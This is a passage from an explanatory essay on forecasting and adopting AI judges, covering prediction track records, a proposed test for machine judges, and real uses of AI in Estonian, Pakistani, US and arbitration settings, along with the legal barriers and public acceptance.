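One of the doubters' predictions has been fairly accurate. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that a mechanical judge would be extremely conservative, interpreting the text of the law without considering anything else. Posner and Saran's models behaved much as he predicted, although Katz and Zamir's models set the rules aside when told to do justice.

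Forecasters who gave numbers also underestimated AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI's future scores on a mathematics test and a test of knowledge across many subjects. AI improved much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated the scores by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

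These contests were about test scores, which are easier to raise than performance in a job. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts with results for a wider range of tasks, some of which AI achieved earlier than forecast and others later. Forecasters expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could when the article appeared.

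Some forecasts give no reasons that anyone could check. In 2020 Terence Mauri, the founder of a think tank, predicted that robot judges would be commonplace in the UK within 50 years. According to Connelly's *Robot judges determining guilt through speech and body temperature 'commonplace'*, they would monitor speech, body temperature, and hand and eye movements, and detect dishonesty "with 99.9% accuracy". The forecast includes no method for reaching either the date or the percentage.

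To support the percentage, researchers would need to test a detector on about 3,000 statements whose truth they knew, and it could not get any wrong. A detector that made one mistake in every 1,000 statements would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test (0.999^3000), so a pass would let researchers be 95 per cent confident that the detector was at least that good. The methods that Loconte and colleagues reviewed make at least 250 mistakes per 1,000.

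### Always twenty years away?

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey, so a survey of 67 scientists could count for no more than one enthusiast's guess.

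The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were quite common. But of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

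Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but they had misread their own data. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. An expert who used a model or gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

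| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. He still sees a tendency in every group except "others" to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The predictions are also less independent than one would expect from their number. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

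The clustering does not prove that anyone was biased. If AI had a constant 3.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be about twenty years, however long people had already waited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also reports that the median forecast in a large survey of researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A habit of saying "twenty years" would have made the date later. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress, since 2047 is 24 years after 2023 and so still fits the pattern of placing AI about twenty years away.

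Shifting every forecast by a few years would not correct these errors, because forecasters in the 1960s expected progress too early and those in the 2020s often expected it too late. Armstrong and Sotala advised greatly increasing the uncertainty in any AI date, and Grace's correction gives no reason to reject that advice. Both 2030 and 2070 are therefore serious possibilities for the arrival of a machine judge.

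### Why forecasters go wrong

A milestone may not mean what forecasters expected. Some early AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. Open Philanthropy (2016) observes that forecasters rarely define precisely the ability they have in mind, so they may be predicting very different things. It adds that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation on a list, it will probably be far better than people at most of the others.

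The wording of a question can change the answer even when its logic barely changes. This probably explains much of the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' dates for when AI could do every task (2047) and every occupation (2116). People asked about tasks may imagine small, separate pieces of work, while people asked about occupations may imagine everything a surgeon or judge does. A survey asking when AI could "find facts, apply law and respond to witnesses" might therefore get an earlier date than one asking when it could "be a trial judge", and we would not know which date to believe.

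Results also depend on who answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median date of 2040 from people at AGI conferences and 2050 from some of the most-cited AI researchers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) shows a wider split, with AI research and policy experts giving a median probability of 50 per cent for digital minds by 2040 and forecasting experts giving 15 per cent. Both groups also misjudged their own colleagues' views, so people who think they are following the consensus in their field may be wrong about what it is. On average, the AI experts guessed that their group's median would be 32 per cent, and the forecasters guessed 30 per cent for theirs.

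Experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI for 2047 may have to wait decades. Armstrong and Sotala list other conditions that help experts, such as repeated tasks and problems that they can analyse objectively or break into parts. Predicting when AGI will arrive meets hardly any of these conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to improve such forecasts by questioning the same panel repeatedly, which may help to show whose forecasts respond best to new evidence.

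Finally, forecasts that extend a recent trend can be wrong in either direction, because progress can slow down or speed up. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. A few years later the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks. By contrast, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, jumped from 2 to 25 per cent within months of the test's release in November 2024.

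### Why law and emotion are harder to forecast

Computers can check programs and formal proofs automatically, so researchers can easily test every new model on the same problems and, within a few years, have a trend to extrapolate. Few answers about law or emotion can be checked this way, so people usually have to grade them, and the graders may disagree.

Human marking also makes progress harder to see. Suppose a panel of judges assesses a system's rulings in 100 cases each year and approves about half. Chance alone could make two years' results differ by up to about 14 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100)). If the system improved by five points a year, the improvement would take about three years to exceed that margin. With 10,000 automatically marked problems, the margin would be 1.4 points, so researchers could see the same improvement within a year.

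For a whole contested trial, there is no trend yet to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from past results works well for tasks AI can already do with some competence, but badly for tasks it cannot do or does very poorly. According to the article, people who rely on extrapolation are likely to underestimate future progress. That may be true of trials too, but the argument doesn't show how large the underestimate would be.

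Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which takes a lot of ordinary work, from progress by insight, which takes a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting when grind will succeed, but bad at predicting insight. If developers could produce a machine judge by staging thousands of disputes and training a system on them, we could estimate the time and cost. If the system had to learn to assess witnesses from far fewer examples, that might require a new idea, and we can't predict when someone will have it.

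People might disagree about whether such a machine exists even after it has been built. Schmidt, a Dutch professor of law and information technology, recalls that the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik would take any bet on his view that computers can judge cases. Van den Herik had already won a bet that a computer would beat the reigning world chess champion. The rules of chess determine who wins a game, but two people who bet on a machine judge could read the same rulings and disagree about who had won the bet. One of the tasks in Asterisk's comparison was giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. Forecasters expected this in 2026, and the article counts it as done in 2022, but that date depends on someone's judgement of what makes an answer good.

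Felt emotion is even harder to forecast. If "digital minds" means machines with experiences, nobody can settle the 2040 question without an agreed test for experience. A useful forecast should therefore address what a system can infer about people's feelings.

### A question that could be settled

A usable forecast question has to specify the work, the people to compare the machine with, the marking, the pass mark and the deadline. It also has to state what help the machine may have, who will judge the result, and what happens if nobody runs the test. Volokh's blind panel can mark the legal part. For a civil claim like Mrs Pell's, the question might be:

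> By 31 December 2035, will a single AI system score no more than five percentage points below experienced trial judges on each of facts, law and feelings? The test would use 400 newly staged civil disputes, and the system would have no human help once a hearing begins.

The three scores would work as follows:

- **Facts:** the percentage of disputes in which the system correctly decides one disputed fact that the organisers have on film, such as whether a rider rang his bell.
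- **Law:** the percentage of its rulings whose result persuades most of a panel of retired judges, who do not know who or what wrote them.
- **Feelings:** the percentage of disputes in which it identifies, from a list of six, the main feeling that one witness privately recorded just after the incident.

The organisers would stage the incidents after the system's training had ended, so it could not have seen them. Four bystanders would watch each incident. Two, chosen at random, would testify before a human judge and the other two before the machine, so nobody would give evidence twice. Some witnesses would earn money if they lied and the judge believed them. This would be a weaker motive than fear of losing a job, but better than asking actors to pretend.

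The five-point margin allows for luck in the scores. Without it, a system exactly as good as the judges would have about an even chance of passing on each score and, if the scores were independent, only about one chance in eight of passing on all three. With the margin and 400 disputes, if the judges score 70 per cent on everything, an equally good system would pass on all three about 83 per cent of the time. A system that was really ten points worse at finding facts would pass on that score only about 7 per cent of the time.

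The test would be expensive but possible. If each hearing and ruling took half a day, the human judges would spend about 1,600 hours in total, less than one person's working year. The panel's time and the witnesses' pay would add to the expense.

The organisers should commit in advance to running the test every year from 2028. Otherwise, a forecaster would also have to guess whether anyone would pay for it, and developers might arrange a test only when they expected to pass. If the organisers never ran it, the forecasting question would be void, because that would not show that no machine could pass. Since the test would use half-day disputes, a pass would not show that a system could manage a long fraud trial.

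Forecasters should give the probability that a system will pass by each of several years, and the probability that none ever will. The organisers could then score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that lower scores are better. If no system had passed by 2030, a forecaster who had put the chance of a pass by then at 80 per cent would score 0.64, and one who had put it at 20 per cent would score 0.04. One result would prove little, but several years of tests would begin to show whose forecasts about machine judges deserved attention.

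## Would courts use such a machine once it existed?

If a system passed a test like that one in 2030, a human judge would still hear Mrs Pell's claim the next morning, because no legislature would yet have given the system the power to decide it. Passing the test would establish when a machine could do the job, but when courts adopted it would depend on what legislators, judges and the public were willing to allow.

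Many predictions about robot judges concern whether machines will be allowed to judge, even when they seem to concern whether machines will be able to. For example, Kokotajlo's point about legal protection for judges' jobs is a forecast about what legislators will do. John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, mixed the two questions in his annual report for 2023. He predicted that "human judges will be around for a while", a line that the University of Chicago quotes in its account of a lecture by Posner. One of his reasons was that a shaking hand or a quivering voice can matter when a judge assesses a defendant's sincerity. This reason concerns ability, and it is doubtful because people also read such signs badly.

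At a Supreme Court hearing about arbitration, Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky, the lawyer who rates robot advocates highly, whether the justices should ask Claude to decide the case. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Justice Alito*, reports that people in the courtroom laughed and Unikowsky promptly answered "No." An advocate could hardly have given the justices any other answer. They did not discuss whether Claude would have decided the case correctly.

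Courts can be slow to adopt even simple technology. Cheap video calls existed for more than a decade before the 2020 pandemic made remote hearings routine in many countries. Adopting a machine judge would be much harder, because somebody would have to test it on real disputes, a legislature would have to change the law and perhaps the constitution, and appeal courts would have to rule on legal challenges. If those steps came one after another and each took several years, courts might not start using the machine until decades after it was able to judge cases.

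In simple disputes, courts can automate decisions that need no judgment long before any machine is able to exercise it.

### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine judge, does not exist. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design one for a backlog of small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and says the public sector never had such a project, "or even an ambition" for one.

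Estonia does have an older and much simpler system. A creditor who claims up to €8,000 can apply online for a payment order, which software generates from the information the parties supply. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments, according to the University of Oxford's *Estonia* (2026), a guide to AI in the country's justice system. Court staff still check some things, such as whether the debtor received the documents. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand, 2023) dates this semi-automatic procedure to 2006, long before LLMs. According to a summary of Estonian law from the University of Naples Federico II, a judge, an assistant judge or the information system itself may issue an order.

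The software does not have to understand the dispute, because usually there isn't one. If the debtor objects, the claim can move to ordinary proceedings before a judge. Figures from Külli Luha, an analyst at the ministry, show what happened to the applications that the courts dealt with in 2025:

| Outcome | Debts | Child and family maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Order granted | 21,451 (63%) | 397 (43%) |
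| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 (22%) | 344 (37%) |
| Dismissed | 750 (2%) | 12 (1%) |
| Closed for other reasons | 4,236 (12%) | 179 (19%) |

The debt applications took 60 days on average, while ordinary civil claims decided on the merits took 385. Most of that difference probably comes from the debts being undisputed rather than from the software.

Estonian courts later agreed to stop using the procedure for consumer-loan claims for the time being. Before they help a lender collect, they have to check that it behaved responsibly, which requires evidence. Härmand, a judge, said in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* that the payment-order procedure does not allow a court to compare the facts with the evidence. By Luha's count, the courts dealt with 58 per cent fewer consumer-credit applications in 2025 than in 2023.

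So courts can adopt a machine before it is capable of the work, and they can also reverse that decision. A procedure that worked well for unpaid phone bills was also being used for loans that somebody should have examined, and creditors could enforce the resulting orders against people who had not objected. A debtor's failure to object is weak evidence that the debt is lawful, because the debtor may not know the rules on lending or may be too frightened to open the letter.

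Estonia's courts may still automate more. The chief justice, Villu Kõve, said in 2020 that AI might handle some standard matters from start to finish if they left no room for discretion, with people handling disputes and appeals. The courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030 is more cautious, providing for AI to draft decisions in standardised cases but leaving final responsibility with judges.

### Arbitration by consent

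Posner thinks AI may first come into use in private adjudication. In arbitration, the parties agree to be bound by a private decision-maker, so they can try a new method without waiting for a legislature to redesign the courts.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, has started to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to argue on paper, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summary. A human arbitrator then reviews the summary and the parties' comments, and has the system write a legal analysis and a draft award.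 The arbitrator can change any part of the draft and decides the final award.

By the AAA's own figures, early tests suggested savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, compared with ordinary arbitration on documents. But the system had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a builder and a customer are in dispute, whoever owes the money has little reason to want a quicker decision. Companies could name the AI arbitrator in their contracts, but it might be years before those contracts led to disputes.

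The system could not take Mrs Pell's claim even if the bakery agreed. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the system "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. The AAA plans to extend it to other kinds of dispute, so this limit may change.

It is also unclear how much of the deciding the human arbitrator does. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must examine the parties' papers. The arbitrator's review is the safeguard, but reading every exhibit before looking at the draft saves less time than reading only the draft.

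### What judges use AI for

The largest experiment with AI in courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in using it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

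Court records counted resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with more trained JudgeGPT users to districts with fewer. A district with the median level of exposure resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Trained judges used the tool about four times as much as those who had only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, where a made-up answer is harder to spot.

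The extra speed did not seem to lower quality. Appeals fell slightly, and when GPT compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment, it rated the later ones slightly better. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who compared opinions without knowing which were which, agreed with GPT about 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent. But the later opinions also contained more AI-written text, and a model may rate prose like its own more highly. A well-written opinion can also reach the wrong result, and appeals can miss such errors because many people who lose a case cannot afford to appeal. The experiment is good evidence that AI helps judges work faster, but weaker evidence about whether they decided correctly.

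Judges in the United States have taken up AI without any national programme. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30 per cent) and document review (about 16 per cent). One respondent in five formally prohibited AI in chambers, and one in four had no official policy.

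Because so few judges replied, the share of all 502 who have ever used AI could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply had used it, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who use AI and worry about how that looks may have been less willing to answer.

Kevin Newsom, the federal appeals judge who asked ChatGPT about "landscaping", has been unusually open about using AI. For a second separate opinion in 2024, he repeatedly asked several models what it means to "physically restrain" a robbery victim, to see whether their answers agreed. But he told an audience at Harvard Law School that judges should not ask ChatGPT how to decide a case, and he called part of his reluctance the "ick factor". Another speaker, the researcher Carissa Chen, had a more practical objection. In more than 800,000 queries, she found that an irrelevant remark,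 such as that red is the best colour, could change a model's answer.

In Germany, the Frankfurt local court has tested a system called Frauke on air passengers' claims for delayed flights, which are numerous and very similar. Frauke extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests passages from earlier rulings, but the judge decides who wins. As in Pakistan, the software shortens the work around the decision, and courts can use it this way even if it doesn't understand law, facts and feelings together.

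### The legal barriers

Constitutions and human-rights treaties generally imply that judges are people, though few state this explicitly. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges". The US Constitution protects federal judges' tenure and pay, protections that make little sense for software. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. A government could argue that a well-tested machine is more impartial than a person, but the machine might not be independent if a ministry or company could change how it decides with an overnight update.

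European data-protection law also gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that a computer makes alone. The right has exceptions, including decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An ordinary statute may therefore be enough to allow such decisions, which makes this a weaker barrier than a constitutional one.

The EU's AI Act allows AI in courts but classes systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, as "high-risk". These systems require risk assessment, accuracy and human oversight, while those for purely administrative work are exempt. According to the Act's preamble, humans must still make the final decision. The duties for high-risk court systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

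The Act could regulate a judge's AI research assistant more strictly than a program that issues payment orders, because software that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

Appeal courts have begun to warn judges about AI, for reasons that go beyond its mistakes. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in his work on an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes the court's view that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". A more accurate tool would not resolve that concern, and might make it worse by giving judges more reason to rely on it.

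A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal citation in the award, and describes the case as the first of its kind to become public. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for assistance, but objected that this one had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). The invented citations were the evidence that he had done so. If the tool had cited real cases correctly, he might have delegated just as much without anyone finding out.

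American law on this point is still open. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party argued that an arbitrator who lets AI write the decision has exceeded his powers, as if he had handed the case to another person. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* explains that the court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the argument.

Warnings and annulments may also discourage judges and arbitrators from admitting that they use AI. Posner expects judges to rely on it more and more, without always acknowledging it. If he is right, AI could shape most rulings while every court still officially forbids it to decide anything, and it would be hard to tell, even afterwards, when courts adopted it.

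### Whether the losing side would accept it

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI should never replace judges. He values it for managing documents in complex fraud cases, but argues that a judge needs empathy and that moral and emotional responses are part of judging. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* also quotes his testable prediction that people will not accept adverse decisions from a machine "as readily as they will accept them from a human being".

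In two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public how fair they found legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, which gives Sumption some support. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, people rated the AI proceedings as no less fair than the human ones.

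People seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine could understand the litigant's point of view. If so, permission to use machine judges would depend partly on their ability, since a good public record of correct decisions would weaken some of the resistance.

However, participants in these experiments read about someone else's case. Mrs Pell, with a broken wrist and perhaps no compensation, might feel differently about a machine that had rejected her account. A better test would let real litigants in small claims choose a human or machine judge, randomly assign one to those willing to accept either, and record how often the losers appealed or refused to pay.

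How much work a machine would save a court also depends on how many losing parties accept its decisions. Suppose it decided 1,000 claims and every loser could ask for a new hearing before a human judge. If one in five did, judges would hear 200 cases instead of 1,000. If they all did, the machine would add a stage without reducing the number of cases judges hear.

### Which decisions might go first

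In a 2023 speech to Scottish lawyers, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge for civil cases in England and Wales, said people were unlikely ever to accept a machine's decision about something as personal as a child's welfare. But he said they might come to trust machines with commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expect. As safeguards, he wanted the parties to know that a machine was deciding their case and to be able to appeal to a human judge.

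Vos's spectrum is more useful than a single date for "robot judges", because courts could adopt them for one kind of case and never for another. But it mostly ranks cases by how personal the decision is, rather than how hard it is for a machine. Mrs Pell wants compensation, so her claim falls towards the end where Vos expects trust to come early. Yet the judge in her case has to choose between two witnesses and assess a frightened woman's honesty, which current systems do badly. A dispute between two large companies over the wording of a contract would be a better place to start, since it is impersonal and may need no witnesses.

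The pressure to begin will be greatest where courts are most overloaded. Brazil has an estimated backlog of 80 million cases and is already using more AI to process claims. For someone facing a ten-year wait, the alternative to a machine is that wait, rather than a prompt hearing before a careful human judge. But the governments with the longest queues may also have the least money for testing.

Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon. One of his main reasons is that even a machine that reasoned well would be hard to fit into the court hierarchy, where judges review each other, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure. He also wants people to keep deciding the closest cases, where a judge could reasonably rule for either side. If the result comes down to a coin toss, he would rather a person tossed the coin, "so we can argue about it". Greater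 accuracy would give him no reason to change his mind about these cases, because neither answer is more correct than the other.
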